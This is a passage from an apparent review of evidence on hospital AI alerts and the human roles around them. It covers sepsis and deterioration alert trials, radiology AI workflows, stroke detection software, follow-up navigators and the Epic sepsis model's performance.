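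The advice might not have helped patients even if everyone had followed it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an automated alert combined with a standard set of treatment steps among 2,208 adults in China who developed kidney injury in hospital. Staff diagnosed the injury more often and treated it more, but patients did no better.

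On the other hand, Churpek and colleagues cite BigpAK-2, a 2025 trial in which preventive treatment reduced kidney injury after surgery. A urine test, not an AI tool, identified 1,180 patients at risk. Staff gave the full set of recommended treatments to 47% of patients in one group and 5% in the other, a far bigger change in care than the kidney action team achieved. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 14.4% of the first group and 22.3% of the second. Staff also treated these patients before kidney injury occurred, whereas patients in the Chinese trial and the kidney action team trial already had it.

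### Two trials with similar alerts in St Louis

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis ran two trials of alerts for patients likely to need intensive care. It used much the same algorithm in both but sent the alerts to different people.

Bailey and colleagues reported the earlier trial in *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (2013). During 2011, alerts from four wards went to the charge nurse, the senior nurse running the shift, and alerts from four similar wards were hidden, with the wards assigned at random. The charge nurse was supposed to assess the patient and then call the physician, or the rapid response team if the patient was much worse.

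Among patients who triggered alerts, 192 of 1,194 (16.1%) went to intensive care on wards that received the alerts, compared with 166 of 1,159 (14.3%) on wards that didn't. The death rates were 10.6% on wards that received alerts and 10.1% on the others. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the alerts runs from about 1.9 percentage points fewer deaths to 3.0 points more. The true uncertainty is larger because the trial randomised wards instead of individual patients. Nobody checked whether the charge nurses made the calls, so the trial can't show whether the calls didn't help or were never made.

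The hospital then tried sending the alerts to a rapid response nurse, who had more emergency training and no other clinical duties. Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, randomised 571 patients who triggered an alert in early 2013. The alert stayed hidden for half of them. For the other half, it went to the nurse's phone, and the nurse was meant to respond within 20 minutes.

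This nurse did the work of an alert reviewer and could also start the response, but rates of intensive care admission and death were still almost identical in the two groups. In the alert group, 17.8% went to intensive care, against 18.2% of the other group (odds ratio 0.97, interval 0.64 to 1.49), and 7.3% died, against 7.7% (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.51 to 1.76). The average hospital stay was shorter in the alert group, at 8.4 days against 9.4, a statistically significant difference. This could be a real benefit, but the researchers compared many outcomes, and one may differ by chance.

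The trial was much too small to contradict Kaiser's result. A trial would need about 6,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% fall from a death rate of 7.7%, and Kollef and colleagues had fewer than 300 in each. Their confidence interval includes both Kaiser's benefit and a serious harm.

Usual care was also quite active by then, and ward staff already called for help readily, which left less for a reviewer to add. Staff on these units called the rapid response team 194 times in 2010 and 415 times in 2012. Even in the group with hidden alerts, the rapid response nurse phoned the treating physician to discuss 19.6% of patients, compared with 28.7% in the alert group.

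Both trials are now more than a decade old. Newer tools have better data and hospitals have more experience with them, so the results are weak evidence about a programme starting today. They remain useful as a warning that an alert can identify very sick patients without helping them. In 2011, patients with an alert were about nine times as likely to die as patients without one.

### Reviewers who chased overdue cancer tests

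Alert review looks better in slower work, such as diagnosing cancer. *Electronic Trigger-Based Intervention to Reduce Delays in Diagnostic Evaluation for Cancer* (Murphy, Wu, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) used simple computer rules to search records for abnormal results that nobody seemed to have followed up. These included blood in the stool, iron deficiency anaemia, a raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level and a suspicious scan.

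The researchers randomised 72 primary care clinicians, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same group. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Research: Electronic Triggers Reduce Delays in Cancer Diagnosis Evaluations*, the researchers read the flagged patients' records themselves to confirm the delay before contacting the clinician. They did not notify clinicians in the comparison group.

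By the end of the study, 73.4% of the patients whose clinicians got messages had received the recommended investigation, compared with 52.2% of the others (relative risk 1.41, interval 1.25 to 1.58). The median time to investigation for possible bowel cancer fell from 200 days to 104. Waits also got shorter for possible prostate cancer, but did not clearly change for possible lung cancer, which was flagged in only 19 patients. The trial measured investigations, which are easier to change than deaths, so it doesn't show that patients lived longer.

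In *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers* (2016), Meyer, Murphy and Singh describe how reviewers first sent clinicians a secure email, then phoned if nothing happened, and finally told the clinic's director. Some clinicians still did not respond, which weakened the effect, according to the systematic review *Strategies to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*. Healio's *Emails, phone calls useful in alerting PCPs to delayed follow-ups* (2016) reports that the team suggested case coordinators as a back-up, to take charge of cases when alerting the clinician was not enough.

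Like Kaiser's study, this trial tested the rules and the reviewers together, so it can't show how clinicians would have responded to the same flags if the computer had sent them automatically. The reviewers checked the record first, which must have spared clinicians some messages about patients who had already had the test elsewhere.

### Systems that alert bedside staff directly

A separate reviewer does not seem essential. Several of the best results come from tools that send alerts straight to the treating staff, though some tools of this kind have failed.

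Alerts from COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, go to emergency nurses, who filter them for the physicians. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) summarises an evaluation of the model by Boussina and colleagues. In the five months after launch, the in-hospital sepsis death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than before (interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. Staff also completed the standard set of sepsis treatments more often.

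Nurses dismissed only 5.9% of COMPOSER's alerts. They could respond that they suspected no infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they had notified a physician. The nurses were doing much of an alert reviewer's work, but for patients they could see. The benefit appeared at only one of the two hospitals, and Kwong and colleagues suggest that patients at the other may have been too ill for earlier treatment to help. The study made only a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the benefit. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching.

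TREWS, a sepsis tool used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, also shows its alerts to treating clinicians. In *Nature Medicine* in 2022, Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged before they had antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one confirmed it in that time. The tool was used for all these patients, so the study compares how quickly clinicians responded to it. But clinicians may respond fastest when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove such differences.

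The CONCERN trial (Rossetti and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) has a stronger design. It randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with 60,893 hospital stays. The tool uses signs in the records that nurses are worried about a patient, such as extra vital-sign checks and comments, to give the treating team a green, yellow or red rating. The risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower on units that had the tool (hazard ratio 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.78). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because staff moved patients sooner. No remote nurse screened the ratings, although they reflected bedside nurses' judgment.

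A randomized stepped-wedge trial of simple sepsis rules in Saudi Arabia, published in JAMA in 2025, supports the same conclusion. Arabi and colleagues turned on alerts for bedside nurses in 45 wards, in random order, with about 60,000 patients. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by 15% after adjustment (relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). This effect is almost the same as Kaiser's, although the trial did not use remote nurses.

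*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert that Stanford Hospital sends to a patient's nurse and physician at the same time, prompting them to hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be nearly the same apart from the alert. Emergencies such as rapid response calls and moves to intensive care were 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above the threshold. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small.

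Other direct alerts have achieved little. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (Bignami, Berdini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 studies and calls the results mixed. Giannini and colleagues tested a sepsis algorithm in two hospitals and found slightly more use of blood tests and fluids, but no improvement in deaths, length of stay or intensive care transfers. In a randomised trial in an emergency department, more patients received antibiotics within an hour (68.4% against 60.1%), but the median time to antibiotics hardly changed. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, cited by Escobar and colleagues, ward nurses largely ignored an automated warning score because it sent too many alerts, and outcomes stayed the same.

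So hospitals can get good results without a separate reviewer, but a reviewer might still help where a tool sends as many alerts as the one Bedoya and colleagues studied. A better alert threshold might also help there. Kaiser's own researchers say that remote nurses are not the only way to prevent alert fatigue, and that many hospitals may be unable to afford the approach, which Kaiser funds at 21 hospitals.

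### Why the reviewer's share is hard to measure

A hospital that introduces alert review usually installs a tool, hires or reassigns reviewers, trains everyone involved, and gives a response team time to act, all at once. A comparison with usual care measures the combined effect of these changes, so measuring the reviewers' contribution requires a different comparison.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. A hospital adds the parts of a programme one at a time, and the death rate among patients with alerts falls from 20% to 17%. Each of the last three columns is based on the assumption that a different part causes most of this reduction.

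| Arrangement | Deaths if the tool matters most | Deaths if the response team matters most | Deaths if the reviewer matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Alerts go to ward staff | 17.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Response nurses also have protected time | 17.2% | 17.3% | 19% |
| Remote reviewers also screen the alerts | 17% | 17% | 17% |

A study like Kaiser's measures only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in all three columns. Yet for every 100 patients with alerts, the reviewers prevent 2 deaths in the last column and 0.2 in the first. A hospital that already has a good tool and an available response team could pay for reviewers expecting the larger benefit and get the smaller one.

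The parts can also depend on each other, in which case no single share of the effect is correct for each. A reviewer can do little without a responder to call, and a response team can't help a patient it hasn't heard about. The value of adding a reviewer then depends on what the hospital already has, so a result from one hospital may not apply to another, even if the study was perfect.

Remote nurses are also extra trained staff who spend all day thinking about deteriorating patients, so some of the benefit might appear without the tool if the same nurses visited the sickest patients on each ward. To test this, researchers would need a group with the additional nursing hours but no tool, and none of the studies described here had one.

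Each of the two St Louis trials compared sending alerts to a nurse with hiding them. The recipient was the charge nurse in one trial and the rapid response nurse in the other. Between the trials, ward staff learned to call the rapid response team more often and that team gained a dedicated nurse. Any difference between the two results could therefore come from those changes rather than from who received the alerts.

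The kidney trials come closest to isolating the effect of the human role, because the researchers used the tool to identify patients in both groups and randomised only the specialists' advice. But neither trial had a third group whose clinicians received the alert alone, so neither shows whether expert review is better than a direct alert. The most informative trial would compare sending the same alerts straight to the ward with sending them through a reviewer, with the same response team available to both groups.

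### What separates the positive results from the null ones

The studies differ in who received the alert and in how much care changed as a result:

| Study | Who received the alert or flag | Measured change in care | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse | No clear change | 16% fewer deaths within 30 days |
| Bailey and colleagues | Charge nurse | Not measured | No difference |
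| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response nurse | More calls to physicians and more monitoring | No difference in deaths; stays a day shorter |
| Aklilu and colleagues | Physician and pharmacist | 9.5 points more advice carried out | No difference |
| Churpek and colleagues | Research staff, then a kidney specialist | Under half of the advice fully followed | No difference |
| Murphy and colleagues | Record reviewers | 21 points more patients investigated | Not measured |
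| Boussina and colleagues (COMPOSER) | Bedside nurse | More complete sepsis treatment | 17% fewer sepsis deaths |

**Whether the condition is treatable** is the most convincing explanation. Antibiotics treat sepsis, and possible bowel cancer has an obvious next test. Acute kidney injury has no comparable treatment once it has begun, and much of the advice is to stop or avoid things. BigpAK-2 suggests that timing also matters, because a similar approach worked when staff applied it thoroughly before the injury. General deterioration is harder to classify because it includes some patients with sepsis and others whom no treatment can save.

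The results also fit fairly well with how much care changed. Murphy and colleagues' reviewers got many more patients investigated, while the kidney action team's notes produced a small change in treatment and no benefit. But the death rate at Kaiser fell without a visible change in treatment, and in the Chinese trial treatment changed without helping patients. A change in care is probably necessary for patients to benefit, even if researchers sometimes fail to measure it, but not every change helps.

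Persistent follow-up may matter more than formal authority to act, though no trial has tested it separately. The kidney specialists could only advise, and their advice often wasn't followed. Kaiser's remote nurses and the reviewers who chased overdue cancer tests couldn't order treatment either, but they kept checking when nothing happened, and the cancer reviewers could go to the clinic's director. The St Louis rapid response nurse had more direct influence over care than any of them but made no detectable difference to deaths.

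Speed alone doesn't explain much about which programs succeeded. The kidney action team wrote its advice within an hour and the St Louis nurse was meant to respond within 20 minutes, but neither improved the main outcome. The cancer reviewers worked over weeks and succeeded. A better measure is how much of the time to act is left when the message reaches someone who can treat the patient. An hour's delay is trivial for an overdue colonoscopy but could be half of the available time for sepsis.

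These findings are tentative. The main studies number fewer than a dozen and differ in disease, country, decade, tool and outcome all at once, so several explanations fit equally well, including study design. Kaiser and COMPOSER, the two programmes in the table with fewer deaths, did not have randomised comparison groups, and all four randomised trials in the table that measured patients' health found no clear improvement. The large randomised trials that succeeded, CONCERN and the Saudi trial, had no separate reviewer.

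The strongest evidence is against having an expert write advice about established kidney injury and leave the ward to decide whether to use it. The confidence interval in the kidney action team's trial makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely. Kaiser's result is encouraging for reviewers who screen deterioration or sepsis alerts and follow each one until someone has treated the patient, but it does not show how many of the lives saved were due to the reviewers.

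## Coordinating AI in medical imaging

In most hospitals a radiologist reads every scan, whether or not AI has flagged it. Unlike with sepsis alerts, then, nobody has to decide whether a flagged scan deserves a specialist's attention. Somebody still has to get each scan to the right tool, place it sensibly on the reading list, settle disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, and make sure someone acts on the report. Many departments already face this work: a 2024 census by the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for radiologists in the UK, found that 69% of radiology departments used AI.

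### The path of a scan

A radiographer, called a technologist in the United States, positions the patient and takes the images. The machine's settings affect the images that both the radiologist and the AI read. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the UK college, describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of mammograms that the AI flagged, to nearly half. The upgrade had changed the images but not the AI, and the site needed a new threshold for flagging them.

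The scanner sends images to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists view them. Routing rules send copies to the appropriate AI tools, usually based on the type of scan, the body part and the patient's age. If a rule is wrong, the tool never receives the scan, which then looks the same on the reading list as one in which the tool found nothing. Displaying the status of each scan would prevent this confusion. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* encourages developers to show whether a tool is still processing a scan, has analysed it or has rejected it, and why.

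The UK college illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case. A child with a brain bleed has a CT scan in a busy emergency department. The AI triage tool is not approved for children, so it doesn't move the scan up the list. The radiographer notices the bleed but tells nobody, assuming that the AI will prioritise the scan. Without the tool, the radiographer would probably have phoned someone. The radiologist finds the bleed several hours later. The department keeps the tool for adults and changes its system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list.

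The radiologist reads a scan after the tool has analysed it and perhaps moved it up the list. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) recommends training users to interpret the scan themselves before looking at the AI findings, if possible with an extra click to reveal them. This guards against automation bias, but it can't work fully for a tool that reorders the list, because a radiologist who sees a scan suddenly appear at the top can tell that the AI found something.

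The radiologist's report is the official result. The American College of Radiology advises against storing AI outputs permanently unless the radiologist has incorporated them into that report. Once the report is issued, the treating team may have to act within minutes. In other cases, a family doctor may have to arrange another CT in six months for a small lung nodule found by chance, and this follow-up is much easier to forget.

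### Several tools on one worklist

Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT with a possible lung nodule. One tool has put its findings in the PACS, another has posted a risk score on its own worklist, and a third needs a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. Lior Eshel, founder of a company that sells software to combine such outputs, says that adding a second tool breaks workflows. Eshel has a financial interest in this claim, but the problem is easy to demonstrate with a hypothetical example.

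Suppose one tool marks every suspected brain bleed as urgent, and another marks every large nodule as urgent because the patient should see a specialist within two weeks. If the radiologist's list shows urgent scans first, in order of arrival, a patient with a bleed can wait behind patients with nodules. More tools also mean more false flags. If five tools each check a scan for a different condition, with 95% specificity and independent errors, a scan with none of those conditions has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of at least one false flag.

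A department can deal with the first problem by writing its own scale, such as "read now", "read within an hour" and "read today", and assigning every tool's flags to a level. Each developer knows only its own product, so the department has to do the ranking itself, even if it buys a platform that shows all the results in one place. A radiologist should decide the levels, and informatics staff should build them into the worklist. Standards from the UK college, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, require AI to fit into reporting without adding to radiologists' burden, as a third login would.

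### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

The AI and the radiologist can each read an X-ray as positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Take a hypothetical department that X-rays the chests of 2,000 patients, 40 of whom have a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse). The AI and the radiologist each find 36 of the 40. The AI also wrongly flags 59 other patients, and the radiologist wrongly flags none.

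| AI | Radiologist | Scans | Who looks again | What staff record | Warning sign in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 33, all real | Nobody | Times of the flag, the reading and the call to the treating team | A long gap between the flag and the reading |
| Positive | Negative | 62, of which 3 real | The same radiologist, with the AI's marking on screen, then a colleague if doubt remains | That the radiologist saw the flag, and why it was wrong | No reason, or no sign that anyone opened the flag |
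| Negative | Positive | 3, all real | Nobody before treatment; informatics staff check later whether the tool received the scan | The miss, the scanner and the software version | Several misses from one scanner, or long waits for these patients |
| Negative | Negative | 1,902, of which 1 real | Nobody at the time; a second radiologist rereads a sample | The normal report and any later diagnosis | A patient who returns with the condition |

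A second look at an image the AI has flagged as positive should be quick, because most of these flags are false. The American College of Radiology leaves it to each practice to consider whether radiologists should report that they agree or disagree with the AI, and notes that some US states may require them to report the AI's output. A few words are usually enough to explain a disagreement, such as "skin fold", a common cause of false flags for pneumothorax.

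An unexplained dismissal is hard to judge afterwards. The record contains a positive AI result and a report of "no pneumothorax", but no reason for the difference. The radiologist may have examined the marked area carefully or never opened the result. Checking whether the dismissal was correct doesn't show which happened, because a radiologist who dismissed all 62 flags unseen would be right 95% of the time and would miss three patients. The missing reason also matters in court, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something the AI had caught.

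A missed flag can be harder to find because it may look like agreement between the AI and the radiologist. Suppose the AI flags a scan at 2 p.m., nobody opens it until 5.30, and the radiologist then reports a pneumothorax. An audit that only compares the AI's answer with the report counts this as a success, because the delay appears only in the recorded times.

When the radiologist finds something and the AI does not, the radiologist's finding stands and treatment goes ahead. The danger is that a radiologist notices something, sees that the AI found nothing, and dismisses it. The record then shows two negative findings. Recording the radiologist's first impression before showing the AI result would reveal these changes of mind but would slow down the reading.

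The UK college sets out an audit for pneumothorax tools. In the simple version, staff check every scan the AI flagged against the report. This can't find cases the AI missed. The fuller version uses software to search reports for the condition, and an expert radiologist reviews each case where the AI and the report disagree. It counts a scan as a true negative when the AI and the report both find no pneumothorax, even if both missed one. Only later evidence about the patient, such as another scan or a return visit, can correct that error.

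The college also defines an "enhanced detection rate", the share of confirmed cases that the AI found and the original report missed. Staff calculate it while the tool runs in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians. In the example it would be 3 out of 39, or 7.7%, because nobody yet knows about the fortieth case. The rate shows how many extra cases the tool could add, but in practice radiologists would have to believe the three correct flags among 59 false ones.

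For example, the college suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review and closer monitoring. The overall rate doesn't show whether the radiologists or the AI changed, so it helps to count rejected AI flags and findings the AI missed separately. A jump in rejected flags may follow a scanner upgrade, while a jump in missed findings may point to a routing fault. The American college suggests watching how often individual radiologists override a tool, to find people who need training or tools that perform badly. A very low override rate also deserves attention because it can indicate automation bias.

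Comparing thousands of reports by hand is slow. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, recommended using language models to extract findings from reports and compare them with the AI's findings (interview in Hall, 2026, *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*). Radiologists would then check a sample of both agreements and disagreements. Kottler called the approach "absolutely doable" for private practices, but she works for an imaging company and the claim should be tested. Sampling the agreements is a good idea because it is one of the few ways to find cases that both the radiologist and the AI missed.

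### How breast-screening trials settled disagreements

In much of Europe, two radiologists have long read each breast screening mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Researchers have added AI to this system in several ways.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in Lancet Digital Health in 2023, added AI as a third reader, alongside two radiologists, of mammograms from 55,581 women. If the AI or either radiologist flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided together whether to recall the woman. One radiologist plus AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for two radiologists. A later analysis in Radiology found that radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI-only group had cancer,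 compared with 3.4% in the other group. The recall figures alone can't show whether the radiologists were good at picking out the AI's real finds or too quick to dismiss the rest.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists decided whom to recall. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), which suggests that having only one radiologist read some mammograms did not cause more cancers to be missed.

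In Germany, the PRAIM study, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, used AI software with a "safety net". When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses among about 260,000 women in the AI group. PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so its comparison with ordinary reading is weaker than MASAI's.

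All three studies tested software together with a rule for using it, and none tested a coordinator. PRAIM's prompt is the easiest to transfer to emergency scans, because it takes seconds and needs no second person. A consensus meeting suits screening, where a decision can wait a few days, but a radiologist working alone overnight can't hold one.

### Who does the coordinating

The American college's practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, lists the duties of physicians, medical physicists, informatics and IT staff, data scientists, technologists, developers, administrators and lawyers. It does not list an AI coordinator, stroke coordinator or navigator. A hospital that wants one has to create the job by combining duties listed for other roles.

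A radiologist lead is the natural person to rank the tools' flags and rule on disputed scans, because both need clinical judgment. Informatics staff set up routing, make sure results return to the right patient's record, and can tell whether a missing flag means a normal scan or a failed transfer. The medical physicist looks after the quality of the images that go into the AI, and should hear about a scanner upgrade before it happens. Radiographers see the images first, so the department should tell them which patients each tool covers and that they must still phone if they see a bleed.

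Outside the radiology department, a stroke coordinator, often a nurse, runs the hospital's stroke programme and works with neurology, radiology and the emergency department. A nurse navigator tracks patients whose reports recommend another scan or a specialist visit, and follows up on the appointment. Both act after the AI or the radiologist has found something, so they need the report and a way to reach the patient but have little need for the AI's settings.

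The UK college comes closer to describing a single coordinating post. It wants each department to make one person responsible for monitoring AI after launch and regularly updating the clinical director. This person could be a radiologist, radiographer or physicist. For tools like the brain-bleed software in the earlier responsibility table, they would do much of the decision support specialist's work.

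In the United States, practices can seek recognition through ARCH-AI, the American College of Radiology's quality programme for imaging AI. Under the college's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, a site attests that it has a governance group, an inventory of its tools, a local testing process, user training and performance monitoring. It also registers for Assess-AI, a national registry that lets it compare its tools' results with those of other sites. Practices that follow the new AI practice parameter can earn the ARCH-AI designation, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*.

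The two documents differ on the clinical champion, however. ARCH-AI calls for a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, while the practice parameter says that the clinical champion who proposes a new tool should not belong to the group. A practice can satisfy both by appointing one radiologist as a permanent member and having others propose new tools. This is sensible anyway, because someone enthusiastic about a product is poorly placed to judge it. The college is also working towards formal accreditation, and its council is expected to approve the programme in spring 2027, according to a paper cited in AuntMinnie's *SIIM*.

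The American college recommends that only physicians who can judge an output's accuracy use the technology, and the UK college says that any visible AI findings must be clearly marked as provisional. This advice is harder to follow with stroke software, which sends alerts to a whole team's phones, sometimes before the images reach the radiologist's usual screen.

### Stroke detection software

A large vessel occlusion is a clot in one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can remove the clot through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, and patients do better the sooner this is done. Treatment requires emergency staff, radiologists, neurologists, anaesthetists and a procedure team to act almost at once, so better coordination should shorten the time from arrival to the start of the procedure.

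*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported a stepped-wedge trial at four Houston hospitals. The software checked CT scans of the arteries for clots and sent alerts to a phone app, which also had an image viewer and group messaging. Three hospitals switched it on in random order, and the fourth, an academic centre, went last because it had more trainees to prepare. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a baseline median of 100 minutes.

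The trial was too small to show whether patients were more likely to live independently after 90 days (odds ratio 1.3, interval 0.42 to 4.0). Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but an 11-minute saving is unlikely to explain such a large drop, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation for it. The trial counted only patients who had the procedure, so it can't show whether the software found people doctors would have missed, or how much time staff spent on false alerts.

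The trial tested the software and the messaging together. Each hospital's stroke coordinators attended weekly meetings before the launch, but the trial did not compare hospitals with and without coordinators. A follow-up analysis, *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026), found that each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a time saving of 2.6 minutes (interval 0.1 to 5.1). The number of users per patient made no clear difference. With only four hospitals, this could simply mean that well-organised teams both talk more and work faster. Still, the results suggest that the number of phones with the app installed is a poor measure of success.

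In the largest study, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues compared 26 hospitals that introduced one company's software with the country's other 81 stroke hospitals. Thrombectomy rates doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% in the first group, which NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) highlights. But they also rose from 1.6% to 2.6% in the other hospitals, 69% of which had adopted AI themselves by the end of the study. The odds of treatment grew by only 24% more at the 26 hospitals than elsewhere (interval 8% to 43%).

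Patients also left smaller hospitals for a thrombectomy centre about an hour sooner when doctors had used the software, with a median of 128 minutes against 192. However, those patients had more severe strokes and had been less disabled beforehand, which makes them better candidates for treatment. Doctors used the software for just over half of patients, and nobody recorded why they left out the rest. Four of the researchers worked for the software company, although Nagaratnam and colleagues state that independent investigators did the analysis. Again, the study tested the software together with whatever training and reorganisation came with it. NHS England had extended such tools to all stroke centres by summer 2024, so researchers can no longer compare English hospitals with and without them.

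Newer studies mostly compare a hospital with its own past:

- *CATalyze-AI* followed 265 patients at two hospitals where remote neurologists decide on transfers. The time from arrival to the transfer request, its main measure, did not change. The time from scan to request fell by about seven minutes.
- *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covered 970 patients in western Sweden. The median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35 after adjustment.
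- Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, studied 222 patients at one US centre. Treatment was faster, but length of stay and the rate of death or hospice care did not differ. One of the researchers worked for the software company.

These studies can't separate the software's effect from that of other improvements, because stroke teams are always under pressure to shorten their times. Still, the reductions tend to occur between the scan and the procedure, where an early alert should help. A fast alert is less useful when the next step is for a radiologist to read the scan. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* cites a prospective study by Savage and colleagues in which a brain-bleed triage tool did not shorten radiologists' turnaround time. None of these studies shows whether a hospital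 with good stroke software also needs a coordinator.

### Navigators for incidental findings

Following up a lung nodule takes months, and the main risk is that everyone forgets about it. In Murphy and colleagues' trial, reviewers did similar work by chasing overdue cancer tests, and more of their patients were investigated. Studies of navigators in imaging have had less consistent results.

A health system can use AI to find patients who need follow-up and a nurse to contact them. Northwestern Medicine in Illinois described such a programme in NEJM Catalyst in 2022. Language software read radiology reports for recommendations about the lungs and flagged about 29,000 in 13 months, roughly 70 a day. It prompted physicians to order the follow-up, and nurses helped chase cases that stalled. The account shows that the arrangement can run at scale. It covers the software and the nurses together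 and has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many follow-ups would have happened anyway.

In a randomised trial published in 2018, Percac-Lima and colleagues tested the use of navigators, without any AI, among 1,200 smokers at US community health centres. Navigators contacted patients, checked whether they qualified for lung cancer screening and helped them to get it. In the navigator group, 23.5% had a screening CT, compared with 8.6% of the others. Persuading someone to have a first scan is different from bringing them back for a second, but both involve many of the same obstacles, including transport, cost and fear of the result.

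The most informative trial separated the software from the people. Atlas and colleagues, in JAMA in 2023, studied 11,980 patients at 44 US primary care practices who were overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cancer screening test. Computer rules, not machine learning, identified them. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to four approaches and counted the patients who completed follow-up within 120 days:

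| Approach | Completed follow-up |
|---|---|
| Usual care | 22.9% |
| Reminders in the electronic record | 22.7% |
| Reminders, plus letters and phone calls to patients | 31.0% |
| Reminders, letters, phone calls and a navigator | 31.4% |

Electronic reminders had no effect by themselves. Contacting patients added about eight percentage points, and the navigator added almost nothing more. Only 135 of the patients had an abnormal lung scan, so the result may not hold for nodules, where the next step is often a repeat CT many months later. A navigator may also help the minority of patients with serious obstacles more than the average suggests. But a hospital that has software to find overdue scans could reasonably start by paying a clerk to write to and phone patients, and keep the nurse navigator for those who still don't come.

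## Maintaining a tool and training its users

A decision support specialist looks after an AI tool from before its launch until the hospital stops using it. In roughly this order, the specialist defines the decision to be helped, runs the tool silently on local patients, chooses the threshold, designs the message, trains the users, monitors the results, investigates faults, controls updates and retires the tool. None of the studies below compared hospitals with and without such a specialist, but they show what goes wrong when nobody does the job, and a few measured the effect of one part of it.

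### Defining the decision

Writing down the decision a tool will support before choosing a product prevents trouble later. A decision specifies who acts, what they do and how soon. "Which ward patients should a nurse examine for sepsis in the next half hour?" does this, but "detect sepsis" does not. If the nurse has time to examine six extra patients per shift, even an accurate tool is useless if it flags twenty.

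The specialist also has to decide what counts as a correct alert. No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers identify cases from billing codes or from combinations of test results and treatments. The same tool can seem accurate under one definition but not another, as hundreds of US hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

### How the Epic sepsis model performed

Epic, which released the model in 2018, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that the model had an AUC of 0.63 on their own hospital's patients.

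According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. The model sent no alert in 1,709 of those sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Doctors already knew about many of the cases the model caught. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it picked up only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

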